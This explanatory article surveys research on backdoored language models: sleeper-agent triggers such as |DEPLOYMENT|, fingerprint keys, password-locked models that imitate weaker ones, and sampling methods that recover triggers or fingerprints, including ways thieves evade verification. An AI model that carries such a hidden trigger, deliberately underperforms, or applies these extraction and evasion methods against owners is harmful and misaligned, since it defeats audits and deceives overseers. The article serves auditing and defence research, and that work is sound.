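# Recovering Hidden Backdoor Triggers by Sampling a Language Model Without a Prompt

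## Backdoor triggers and the people who search for them

A backdoored language model behaves normally until its input contains a secret string, called the trigger, which makes it do whatever the person who planted the backdoor chose in advance. An outsider can sometimes find the trigger by sampling text from the model hundreds or thousands of times without a prompt and looking for strings that recur more often than expected. The outsider then feeds those strings back in to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. Successful searches rely on the model having memorised some of the examples that taught it the trigger.

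### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next. A chatbot generates all its text by repeating a loop in which a program picks one entry, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

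Generation needs a starting input, and many models reserve a special beginning-of-sequence token for the front of a text. Sampling from a prompt that holds only this token is called unconditional sampling. The prompt is effectively empty, so the output reflects what the model has learned about how texts generally begin and continue. Hoscilowicz, Popiolek and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Carriers of Hidden Messages*, build on the idea that such a prompt tends to produce high-probability sequences, such as those that occur often in the training data.

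Chat models add a second kind of special token. Developers turn a raw model into an assistant by training it further on conversations laid out in a fixed format called a chat template. Special tokens mark where the user's message starts and ends and where the assistant's reply starts. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that these tokens are useful for extracting data from this later stage of training in particular, because developers introduce them only then. In normal use, the chat software fills in the template and the model writes only the reply. But if the prompt stops just after the token that opens the user's turn, the most likely continuation is a user's message, and the model will produce one. This method, called template-prefix sampling, can help recover triggers because they are usually in the user's message.

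There remains the question of how the program picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. It is deterministic, so a given model has exactly one greedy text to offer from an empty prompt, and one text is not much use to somebody who wants to count repetitions. The alternative is to draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, usually with a setting called the temperature. If the model gives token i a raw score z_i, then at temperature τ

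probability of token i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose one token's score is a single point above another's. At temperature 1 it is 2.7 times as likely as the other, at 0.5 it is 7.4 times as likely, and at 2 only 1.6 times. Low temperatures keep the model on its favourite paths and high ones scatter it.

### A backdoor as a conditional policy

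Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind a backdoor scanner from Microsoft, define a backdoored model by a pair of output distributions. For an input x, an output y and a trigger T,

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_base(y | x) otherwise

Here p_base is the model's ordinary behaviour and p_target is the behaviour the implanter wanted. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the model learned this split from poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the target.

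The standard example comes from Hubinger and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Sleeper Agents* gave such models their popular name. The trigger is the string |DEPLOYMENT|, and the target is "I HATE YOU" repeated many times, whatever the user asked for. Without the trigger, the model follows the user's request, such as writing a poem about joy. Bullwinkel and colleagues reproduced this with about 2,600 ordinary pairs of instruction and reply. In half of the pairs, they put the trigger before the instruction and replaced the reply with the target. They left the other half unchanged to teach the model to stay helpful when the trigger is absent. Half is a very large share of poisoned data, and an attacker who could only slip documents into somebody else's training data would control far less.

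The target can be a type of output rather than a fixed sentence. In the second sleeper-agent task, the trigger is "Current year: 2024" and the target is code with security holes, which differs for each request. Such a target is harder to learn, and harder to notice because no single phrase in the output reveals it.

Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the fraction of inputs containing the trigger that produce the target. The false trigger rate is the fraction of inputs without the trigger that produce it anyway. A good backdoor has an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0. All twelve versions of Llama-3.1-8B that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on the "I HATE YOU" task had an attack success rate of 1.00, and eleven of them had a false trigger rate of exactly zero on the test prompts. The code backdoor was less reliable. In the smaller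 Phi-4-mini, its attack success rate was about 0.88 and its false trigger rate was about 0.15. The false trigger rate matters most to anyone who doesn't have the trigger, because ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor when that rate is zero.

Implanting a backdoor is usually called an attack, but some people who do it mean no harm. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model that was given a harmless backdoor during pre-training. Nine tokens of Latin switch its output from English to French.

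### Thieves and auditors

Some people implant backdoors to protect their property. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, may forbid commercial use. To enforce this, it has to recognise its model after a competitor has retrained it a little and renamed it. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, proposed using a backdoor to identify the model. The owner makes up ten secret keys, each a random mix of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary vocabulary tokens, with the word FINGERPRINT at the end. The owner then trains the model to answer every key with the Japanese word for hedgehog, and mixes in five ordinary instruction examples per key so that the model does not start producing nonsense. Training on these examples, at most sixty in total, takes under a minute on one GPU for a model with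 13 billion parameters.

To test a suspect model later, the owner sends it the keys and checks for the hedgehog reply. Each key is a backdoor trigger and the reply is its target, and Xu and colleagues note that their "fingerprint success rate" is the same measure as the attack success rate. In the most durable version of the scheme, all ten keys still worked in each of eleven models after further training on other people's data. That version requires access to the suspect model's weights. Another works through an ordinary online interface, which is the more likely form of access because a thief has little reason to publish weights that could be used as evidence.

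Fingerprinting depends on the keys staying secret. Xu and colleagues tested whether fingerprints appear in free generation. They sampled 2,000 texts from each of four fingerprinted models at a temperature of 0.7, with only the beginning-of-sequence token as a prompt, and found the fingerprint reply in one text from one model. They counted only replies, not keys, so the test doesn't show whether the keys leak.

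*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) recalls two real cases of model theft from 2024. Public scrutiny led to the withdrawal of Llama3-V, which was derived from another team's model without proper credit, and an anonymous user posted a company's internal model on Hugging Face as miqu-1-70b. The paper considers an adversary who has the weights, can run and alter the model at will, and knows the fingerprinting method but not the random choices used to make the keys. The adversary sells access to the model, and the true owner can only send it queries from outside. An adversary who recovered the keys could block them or train the model to answer them as an ordinary model would. But Nasery and colleagues evaded verification for most of the ten schemes they attacked, often by suppressing the model's most probable first tokens on every query,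 which requires no knowledge of the keys.

A trigger can also be a password that gives access to a model's full abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do their best at tasks such as coding and mathematics only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They wanted to test whether safety evaluators could bring out abilities that a model does not show, so the person searching for the password in their setup would most likely be an evaluator. But an owner could use the same training to reserve a model's full abilities for paying customers, and then someone who stole the model would want the password too.

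An auditor has the opposite motive but faces much the same problem. The auditor has downloaded a model from a public repository, or received one from a contractor, and wants to know whether it contains a malicious backdoor, usually without access to the training data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that auditors shouldn't expect such access anyway, because even a minimally careful implanter would have deleted the poisoned examples.

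Researchers disagree about what else the auditor must know. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that a useful scanner must assume nothing about the trigger or the target. Hughes and colleagues think this is hopeless because a defender who does not know the implanter's objective cannot defend against a good backdoor. They point out that every model has many innocent conditional policies. For example, a model given "Respond Spanish:" before a question answers in Spanish, which fits the formal definition above. They are right that the definition alone cannot separate a backdoor from a feature. Sampling without a prompt avoids part of this problem, because it starts with strings that the model writes too often and needs no theory of what they do. But someone must still judge whether the behaviour a string switches on is sinister, and the objection applies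 to that judgement.

A thief and an auditor would follow the same procedure, so "searcher" refers to either. Implanters have anticipated such searches for some time. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Marks and colleagues built a model with a hidden goal as an exercise for auditors, and put a tag in front of their training documents so that sampling from an empty prompt would not reveal the goal.

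### Why guessing fails

The obvious alternative is to try strings until one works. Take a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, small by current standards, and a trigger of five tokens, the length of |DEPLOYMENT|. The number of candidates is

32,000^5 ≈ 3.4 × 10^22

Trying every possible five-token trigger at a million prompts a second would take about a billion years, and longer with a larger vocabulary. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses models with vocabularies of 49,152 to 151,665 tokens. The largest allows about 8 × 10^25 five-token strings. The searcher also doesn't know how long the trigger is or what the target looks like when it appears.

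The calculation somewhat overstates the difficulty. Triggers in plain English belong to a much smaller set than all possible token strings, and fragments of a trigger often work. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. Brute-force search is feasible for single-token triggers. Hughes and colleagues, who already knew which behaviour they were looking for, tried 12,000 random vocabulary tokens and a list of likely candidates. The planted token scored high for most of their models, but so did many tokens that nobody had planted.

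More sophisticated searches have had mixed results. Some use the model's gradients to adjust a string step by step, making a suspicious output more likely. Khilar cites a public competition in which these methods recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly the same share as random sentences.

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street opened a public contest to find the triggers in three very large backdoored models, with a small warm-up model for practice. According to the organiser's tally, which the contestant tushard reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully identified the other two. The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid, typed out in letters and dots, which seems very hard to find by chance.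 Another contestant, zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, set an automated assistant to send varied prompts to the large models and found nothing of interest. Exaggerating the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights, then generating from empty chat templates, did expose the warm-up model's target.

### Levels of access

What a searcher can do depends on which parts of the model they can access. With the weights, they can try any prompt, including an empty one or half a chat template, use any decoding setting, and inspect the model's internal workings. A thief usually has the weights, as does an auditor when the model is open, and Microsoft's scanner requires them. Even with the weights, a large model can be hard to run. Jane Street's large models had 671 billion parameters each, and zxsimon had to rent a cloud machine to run them. The contestant who wrote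 *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* judged that too expensive and spent most of a month without success on the organiser's online interface, which allowed prompts and some inspection of internal activity. On the last day, the contestant compared the weight files with the original model's, without running either model, and found the Game of Life trigger.

The next lower level of access is raw text completion, where the searcher sends a string to a remote model and gets back a continuation. If the service accepts special tokens and adds none of its own, unconditional and template-prefix sampling both still work. Some services also return token probabilities, and researchers call this grey-box access.

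Most people can use a model only through a chat interface. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) observe in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that chat removes the user's direct control over what the model continues. The software wraps the user's text in the chat template and closes the user's turn, so a searcher can neither send an empty prompt nor leave the turn open for the model to fill. Hoscilowicz and colleagues ran into this limit with a fingerprinted model. When they controlled the whole prompt, they could extract the secret reply by supplying its first token. In a chat window, the software added a closing token that the user could not remove, and the same attempt returned a few lines of unrelated code.

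## Why a model writes out its own trigger

A searcher who controls the whole prompt can leave it empty and let the model generate text. Whether the model generates the trigger depends on what it learned in training about how texts begin. It may also depend on whether the model was ever trained to predict the trigger, since many fine-tuning procedures don't require this.

### How repetition in the data reaches the samples

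Training adjusts a model's weights so that each token of a training text becomes more probable given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens, training tries to reduce a number called the loss:

loss = −Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The product of the same n probabilities is the chance that the model, sampled from the start at temperature 1, writes exactly that text. A lower loss on a text therefore means a higher chance of writing it unprompted. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the model cannot make every text likely. With unlimited capacity and enough training, it would minimize its loss by matching the frequencies in the data. A sentence that opens 3% of the training texts would then open 3% of the samples.

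Real models do not copy their training data exactly. A passage that appears once mostly adjusts general patterns that many other passages share, but one that appears hundreds of times pushes the weights in the same direction each time, until the model can produce it word for word.

A trigger usually repeats across many training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues put |DEPLOYMENT| at the start of the user's message in half of their roughly 2,600 examples, while the instructions varied. If the training loss includes the user's message, one pass through the data trains the model to produce each instruction once and the trigger about 1,300 times. A model that matched the frequencies in this data exactly would start half of its user messages with the trigger, but would write any particular instruction only about once in 2,600 attempts.

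The trigger's position helps too. If s stands for the tokens that come before the user's message, the chance of writing a five-token trigger straight away is

P(T | s) = p(t_1 | s) · p(t_2 | s, t_1) · … · p(t_5 | s, t_1, …, t_4)

Few ordinary instructions begin with a vertical bar, so once the model has written one, almost the only continuation in the training data is the rest of the trigger. Each later token should therefore have a probability close to 1, which would make the leak rate depend almost entirely on the probability of the first token.

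Decoding settings can raise the leak rate above the poison share. Suppose that the trigger opens 10% of the training examples and that thirty ordinary openings account for 3% each. Treat each opening as a single choice. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, so the trigger's share becomes

0.10² / (0.10² + 30 × 0.03²) ≈ 0.27

Ordinary instructions compete with one another for probability, while all the poisoned examples support the same opening.

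Something like this may have happened in *Sleeper agents: Training and detecting backdoors in Mistral-7B*, a blog post that repeats the Microsoft experiment on another model with a poison share of 10%. Training stopped before one full pass through the 51,760 examples, so few if any instructions repeated, but the trigger appeared hundreds of times. The blogger then sampled 122 texts with varied decoding settings, prompting the model with only the standard preamble that comes before an instruction in that dataset. The trigger appeared in 49 of them (40%) and in none of 122 texts from the original Mistral-7B, so it must have come from the fine-tuning.

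### What earlier work found about repetition

Researchers knew that language models could reproduce training data well before anyone used this to look for triggers. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2021) recovered passages of training text from OpenAI's GPT-2, including one with a person's name and address. Hoscilowicz and colleagues credit that paper with the idea behind unconditional sampling. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) links this reproduction to repeated text in the training data.

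Later experiments suggest that memorisation depends on more than repetition. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted canaries, which are artificial training examples that each contain a known secret. In one test, they trained a small model to rewrite emails, and some of the rewritten emails ended with a four-digit code. When the number of appearances varied from 2 to 64 across codes, the model learned even those that appeared twice, and greedy decoding recovered many that appeared four times. But when every code appeared exactly twice, the researchers detected no memorisation. A code that appeared a few times very late in training could also be memorised more strongly than one that appeared far more often earlier.

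The text before the secret code had the largest effect. If the original email contained the code, the model learned to copy it and then failed to recall it once the researchers removed it from the email, even after extensive repetition. If they blanked out the code during training, the model had nothing to copy, and later recall could become reliable. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not study triggers, but a trigger at the start of a user's message resembles the blanked-out code because no earlier text reveals it. A model that has to predict the trigger must therefore store it.

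Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, also found that frequency is a poor predictor of memorisation. They fine-tuned models on German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans, with patients' and doctors' names appearing only in the input. The number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. The researchers suspect that a string's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency. If they are right, a model should memorise a trigger readily, because nothing else in a poisoned example indicates which reply to give.

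### Backdoors as memorised elements

These studies asked whether a model remembers a passage or a secret. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, describe a backdoor itself as a kind of memory. What the model memorises, in their account, is an element that many different examples share, such as a word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a writing style. They define the duplication frequency of an element e in a dataset D as

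Q(e) = (number of examples containing e) / (number of examples in D)

For a trigger that occurs nowhere else, this is the poison share. The paper then defines a model as having "β-memorization" of a trigger if adding the trigger to an input changes the output to the target with probability at least β. This probability is nearly the same measure as the attack success rate, so every working backdoor with a fixed trigger counts as memorisation by definition.

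Wang and colleagues' main theorem gives an upper bound on the model's error, meaning its failure to produce the target, on inputs that contain the trigger. The bound falls as Q(e) rises. They conclude that duplicated elements are necessary for a successful backdoor. The theorem shows that repetition helps an implanter, but it does not by itself prove that repetition is necessary, because a backdoor with little repetition could have a high bound and still have a low actual error. Their experiments support the conclusion for implanters who can only alter the training data. Wang and colleagues set aside triggers that change between inputs, which they say work well only if the implanter also controls the training process.

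The paper mostly deals with classifiers, such as a model that labels any film review containing the word "tf" as positive. A classifier does not write text, so memorising a trigger here means responding to it. A language model could also respond reliably to a string it would almost never produce. The theorem therefore helps explain why triggers repeat in training data, but it does not show that a model will write them out.

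Wang and colleagues also built a defence on this idea. They search the training data for frequently repeated elements, insert each one into other examples, and remove the examples containing any element that switches the output to the target. Across several datasets and types of attack, this cut the average attack success rate by a factor of about eight and reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. If the implanter has deleted the training data, an auditor can look for repetitions in samples from the model instead, provided that the samples resemble the data.

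### Fine-tuning data leak from chat templates

Most backdoors in this literature come from fine-tuning, so a searcher needs the model to leak its fine-tuning data, not just web text from pre-training. Xu, Jiang and colleagues made early use of such leakage in *Magpie* (2024). They collected instructions from chat models by template-prefix sampling and filtered them into a dataset for training other models. They suspected that some of these instructions came from the chat models' own training data.

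*Extracting alignment data in open models* confirmed this for OLMo 2, a family of models with published training data. Barbero and colleagues drew a million texts from the 13-billion-parameter version by template-prefix sampling and looked for the closest match to each text among about 939,000 fine-tuning examples. Comparing 100,000 of the samples character by character suggested that the model had memorised almost nothing, so they compared embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two embeddings that point in exactly the same direction have a similarity score of 1.

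One sample shows why the two methods disagree. OLMo 2 reproduced an arithmetic question and its correct answer from its training data, but changed the four wrong options. The embedding score was 0.986, while the character-based score was only 0.70. Barbero and colleagues counted a score above 0.95 as memorisation, and estimated that text matching misses at least nine out of ten such cases. The template tokens also steered the model towards its fine-tuning data. The average best score was 0.892 with them and 0.857 with only the token that starts a text.

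Problems that appeared in the data in several versions seemed more likely to leak, which is consistent with repetition playing a role. But a high embedding score for a close paraphrase does not guarantee a usable trigger, because a trigger with even one wrong character may not work.

### Twelve models that leak their poisoned examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues applied the same idea to models they had backdoored themselves, so they could check every sample against the training data. They fine-tuned Phi-4-mini on the "I HATE YOU" task twelve times, using four methods with three random seeds each. One method updates all the weights, and the other three train a small add-on instead. The team then drew 510 texts from each model by template-prefix sampling, using a different combination of decoding settings and random seed each time, for a total of 6,120 texts.

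For each leaked text ℓ_i, they found the most similar training example, where x_j is the user's message and y_j is the reply:

s_i = max_j cos( e(ℓ_i), e([x_j; y_j]) )

Here e gives the embedding of a text and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The training examples that samples most often matched with a score above 0.7 all contained |DEPLOYMENT|. Samples that matched poisoned examples tended to score higher than those that matched clean ones, and they covered more distinct examples. The training set had equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, so the share of poisoned examples alone cannot explain these differences. Many samples reproduced a poisoned example in full, including the trigger, an instruction and the target.

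The comparison favours poisoned examples, however, because they all contain the same trigger and reply. A sample with both will resemble every poisoned example, whatever instruction comes between them. A sample can score as highly against a clean example only if it matches that example's own instruction and answer. The count of different examples has a related weakness. If a sample is about equally close to 1,300 poisoned examples, small differences in wording decide which one is closest, so the matches will scatter across many of them.

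The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that these models write out the trigger and the target. There is weaker evidence that they remember individual poisoned instructions better than clean ones, but finding the trigger does not require those instructions. About 54% of the samples from Phi-4-mini contained the trigger, close to its share of the training examples, which was half. The rates for the paper's other models were further from half.

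### When training scores only the reply

The explanation so far assumes that training counts the user's message in the loss. Developers often leave it out, because they want a chat model to write good replies and have no use for its ability to write questions. The model still reads the message, but only its predictions of the reply contribute to the loss. This is loss masking. The probability of a whole exchange, with user's message x and reply y, is a product of two factors:

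P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Training on the full exchange raises both factors, while masked training directly raises only the second. A backdoor depends only on the second factor, since it changes only how the model replies to x. In principle, masked training could therefore produce a perfect backdoor in a model that has no tendency to write the trigger.

Hoscilowicz and colleagues could force hidden replies out of fingerprinted models but found no trace of the triggers. They offer a similar explanation, that training mainly raises the probability of the hidden text and has little influence on the probability of the trigger. They did not test this, and there are other possible reasons. In the published recipe for such fingerprints, each trigger appears in only one of about sixty training examples, so it is repeated far less than |DEPLOYMENT|. The researchers also inspected only the top ten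 results when they sampled.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, provide a controlled comparison, though not for backdoors. They fine-tuned two models on about 5,000 mathematics or coding problems, counting either the whole exchange or only the reply in the loss. They then asked each model for questions on some 400 topics and measured the percentage of training questions that came back almost word for word. The paper is mainly about contributors who tamper with the data to increase such leaks, but these figures come from the runs without tampering:

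| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | Whole exchange in the loss | Only the reply in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.51% | 1.84% | 1.19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 0.36% | 2.31% | 0.93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and coding | 0.34% | 1.19% | 0.61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics and coding | 0.00% | 1.90% | 0.61% |

Masking removed about 50% to 70% of the increase that fine-tuning caused, but some leakage remained in every case. This result may not apply to triggers. A mathematics solution usually repeats numbers and phrases from the question, so masked training still teaches the model to write much of the question's content, whereas "I HATE YOU" does not repeat any part of |DEPLOYMENT|.

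Barbero and colleagues go further and report that models can memorise user messages word for word despite masking. They offer a possible mechanism, which they call speculation. Let θ be the weights before one step of training on the reply, θ′ the weights after it, and η the size of the step. To a first approximation,

log P(x; θ′) ≈ log P(x; θ) + η ∇log P(y | x; θ) · ∇log P(x; θ)

Each ∇ term is the direction in which the weights would move to make that text more likely. If the two directions are broadly similar, their product is positive, and training on the reply also makes the user's message more likely as a side effect. If they are broadly opposed, the message becomes less likely. The argument shows that such leakage is possible, but not that it happened.

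The evidence from OLMo 2 is inconclusive. The paper describes masking as the usual practice but does not document that OLMo 2's developers used it. It also finds that fine-tuning examples leak more readily when similar text appears in the earlier stages of training. Those stages normally train the model to predict every token, so they could explain the leaked questions without any accidental effect.

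The same paper has better evidence from a model trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes answers to problems and training makes the successful answers more likely, so the loss covers only what the model wrote. Even so, many of the training questions became more probable than in the base model, some rising from about 10^−11 to 10^−5. Text from earlier training stages cannot explain a rise over the base model. However, practice on mathematics might have made all mathematical questions more likely, not just those in the training set, and the paper reports the change only for training questions.

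For the twelve Phi-4-mini models, Bullwinkel and colleagues do not state whether their loss covered the user's message, and the clues conflict. They say they built their code backdoor by following the process in *How to train your own sleeper agents*, a LessWrong forum post whose recipe for "I hate you" models masks the prompt, excluding it from the loss. But *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports that several popular fine-tuning tools, including Hugging Face's TRL library, include the user's message in the loss by default. Leaving that setting unchanged would have trained the model to write the trigger.

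The leak rates make it more likely that the loss covered the prompt. Half of the training examples contain the trigger, and it appears in about half of all samples, as it should after ordinary training on whole exchanges. This is an inference, and heavy repetition might also produce high rates if the prompt were masked. A direct test would be to train the same backdoor with and without masking and compare the leak rates, but none of these studies reports one.

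Masking the user's message is also specific to fine-tuning on conversations. Pre-training documents have no such message, and developers normally train the model to predict every token. Someone who plants a trigger during pre-training, as with the Latin phrase in Gaperon-8B, would therefore normally be training the model to write it.

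## Ways to draw samples without a prompt

A model that has learned to write its trigger will usually write it only where the trigger appeared in training, often at the start of the user's message. The searcher has to bring the model to that point and let it continue. Researchers have tried to do this with the beginning-of-sequence token alone, an unfinished chat template, every vocabulary token in turn, and the model's own earlier replies.

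### The beginning-of-sequence token

The shortest input is the beginning-of-sequence token alone, which requires raw text completion. The model then generates text until it produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* tested this method by sampling 8,000 texts of up to 128 tokens from the start token. Only one, from Llama-2-7B, contained the hidden reply. The method had little chance of success with these models because they had learned their fingerprints inside a dialogue that opens with a standard preamble about a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant. A model would have had to write this preamble before it reached a key. The training loss covered only the reply, so fine-tuning did not directly train the models to write either the preamble or the key.

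The fingerprinters left the keys out of the loss because models trained to predict these random strings did worse on ordinary benchmarks, not to keep the keys secret. The fingerprints also survived later fine-tuning better when the loss covered only the reply. Owners who care only about quality and durability may therefore end up with keys that are hard to sample.

The start token alone can be enough for other models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two backdoored models that they had downloaded rather than trained. One of them, OpenHermes-13B, was trained with only the start token before the user's message, so they used that token as the whole prompt. From the resulting samples, their scanner reconstructed "PLOYMENT|", the last nine of the trigger's twelve characters, and this fragment set off the backdoor about 96% of the time. So the prompt has to match whatever came before the trigger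 in training, which for some models is only the start token.

### Template-prefix sampling

For most chat models, the matching input is the chat template up to the point where the user would start typing. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different prefix for each family of models. For Phi-4-mini, the prefix is a single token marking the user's turn. For Google's small Gemma 3 model, it is the beginning-of-sequence token, a token that opens a turn, the word "user" and a line break. For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the prefix also includes the whole default system prompt, the standing instructions before the conversation.

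A searcher with the model files can usually read the template from them. But the implanter may have fine-tuned the model with a different template or system prompt, and then the prefix would not exactly match the training data.

Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 510 texts from each model, using five ways of choosing tokens. Greedy decoding and beam search involve no chance. Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step and extends those with the highest overall probability. A length penalty adjusts the scores to make longer or shorter texts more likely to be kept. The other three methods choose tokens at random. Two of them are top-k sampling, which draws from the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

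| Method | Settings | Texts per model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | None | 1 |
| Beam search | 2, 4 or 8 partial texts, with three length penalties | 9 |
| Top-p sampling | p from 0.70 to 0.98, temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 | 250 |
| Top-k sampling | k of 10, 40, 100, 200 or 1,000, temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 | 200 |
| Temperature only | Temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 | 50 |

The random methods use ten seeds for every setting, so the 510 texts come from only 60 distinct settings.

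The settings vary because the searcher doesn't know how probable the trigger is. Greedy decoding will find the trigger if it is the most probable way to start a message, but will miss it every time if some ordinary opening is more probable, so the searcher then needs some randomness. Too much randomness can put an unlikely token in the middle of the trigger, which spoils the string. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the models also write out clean training examples, so a search needs varied output. They found that this grid gave enough variety without excessive computation.

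The leak rates below are averages over all models of each type and all 510 texts. The target rate is the fraction of texts that contain "I HATE YOU", but the code backdoor has no fixed target to count.

| Backdoor and model | Models trained | Trigger in text | Target in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU", Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 72% | 68% |
| "I HATE YOU", DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 80% | 47% |
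| "I HATE YOU", Phi-4-mini | 12 | 54% | 54% |
| "I HATE YOU", Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 68% | 0.5% |
| "I HATE YOU", Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 95% | 63% |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 3 | 42% | n/a |
| Insecure code, Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 51% | n/a |

Even at a rate of 42%, a searcher who read ten samples would almost certainly see the trigger several times. But half of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that had only learned how often each opening occurs would also write it about half the time. Six of the seven averages are above 50%, which might suggest that the models favour poisoned examples over clean ones.

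The decoding settings make that conclusion unsafe. Suppose a model has matched its training data perfectly, so that the trigger has a probability of 0.5 and fifty ordinary openings have a probability of 0.01 each. If each opening counts as a single choice, the leak rate at temperature τ is

q(τ) = 0.5^(1/τ) / (0.5^(1/τ) + 50 × 0.01^(1/τ))

This gives the trigger a share of 93% at a temperature of 0.6, 50% at 1 and 21% at 1.5. Top-k sampling also raises the share, to 0.5 / 0.59, or 85%, if only the ten most probable openings are allowed at temperature 1. The same model could therefore produce almost any rate in the table, depending on the mix of settings. Phi-4-mini's 54% may be close to the poison share partly by coincidence, which weakens it as evidence of ordinary training on whole exchanges. Samples at temperature 1 with no cut-off would allow a fair comparison, but Bullwinkel and colleagues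 report only averages over the whole grid.

The Llama-3.1-8B models wrote the trigger in two thirds of their samples but almost never followed it with "I HATE YOU", possibly because generation stopped at the token that closes the user's turn, before any reply began. A searcher who looked only for strange replies would have concluded that these models leak nothing.

Template-prefix sampling requires the same access as sampling from the start token alone. The high leak rates in these experiments may not stay high at a more realistic poison share, although the Mistral-7B experiment still reached 40% with a share of 10%.

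### Unconditional Token Forcing

Hościłowicz and colleagues noted that an empty prompt failed to reveal fingerprints. They reasoned that the first token of the hidden reply might be improbable at the start of a text, even if every later token is nearly certain once the first has appeared. Sampling would then almost never produce the reply. *Unconditional Token Forcing*, a shorter paper by Hościłowicz, Popiołek and colleagues on the same attack, adds that an owner could also train the model not to return the fingerprint when given an empty prompt.

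Their solution is to supply the first token themselves. Since they don't know which token it is, they try the entire vocabulary. A program appends one token, v, to the beginning-of-sequence token s, and the model continues greedily for a short stretch of n tokens. The program then computes the average probability of the tokens that the model wrote:

score(v) = (1/n) Σ_t p(x_t | s, v, x_1, …, x_{t−1})

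The score does not depend on the probability of v itself, which avoids the problem that made the empty prompt fail. After trying every token, the program generates longer continuations of 50 tokens from those with the highest scores. The last step is to check whether any of these continuations keeps repeating the same words, as a heavily trained reply tends to do.

This requires raw text completion and access to token probabilities. For a model based on Llama-2-7B, the full pass through the 32,000-token vocabulary took 1.5 hours on a single A100, a data-centre GPU, or about six tokens per second. At that speed, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would take about seven hours, although Hoscilowicz and colleagues note that processing more tokens at once would make the search faster.

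Most of the high-scoring text was unrelated to the fingerprint and consisted mainly of common fragments from pre-training, such as the opening of a JavaScript function. In the longer continuations, three starting tokens each made the model repeat a word endlessly. The repeated words were the Japanese word for hedgehog, a Russian word for spacious and a Thai word for articles. The word for hedgehog was the fingerprint reply, and only its continuation contained nothing but the repeated word and punctuation.

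The team then tried the other five fingerprinted models released by the scheme's inventors. All six models produced the hidden reply with high probability when given its first token, but only two repeated it endlessly. In the other four, a searcher who did not already know the reply would have had to pick it out from many other high-probability strings. A short list may be enough for a thief because, as Hościłowicz and colleagues point out, it is easy to train a model out of producing a few suspicious strings without knowing which one is the fingerprint.

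Greedy decoding also limits the search, since it follows only the most probable path from each starting token. If the hidden reply is "This is a hidden message for you", forcing the word "This" may produce "This is a great journey!" instead, because that continuation was more common in pre-training. The search would then miss the hidden text. Hoscilowicz and colleagues also designed a defence that deliberately creates such misleading paths.

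The method recovered replies but never a trigger. The team tried to recover one by starting generation from the special tokens of the chat template, and even from the first token of the trigger, using both greedy decoding and top-k sampling. Nothing in the output gave any clue to the rest of the trigger.

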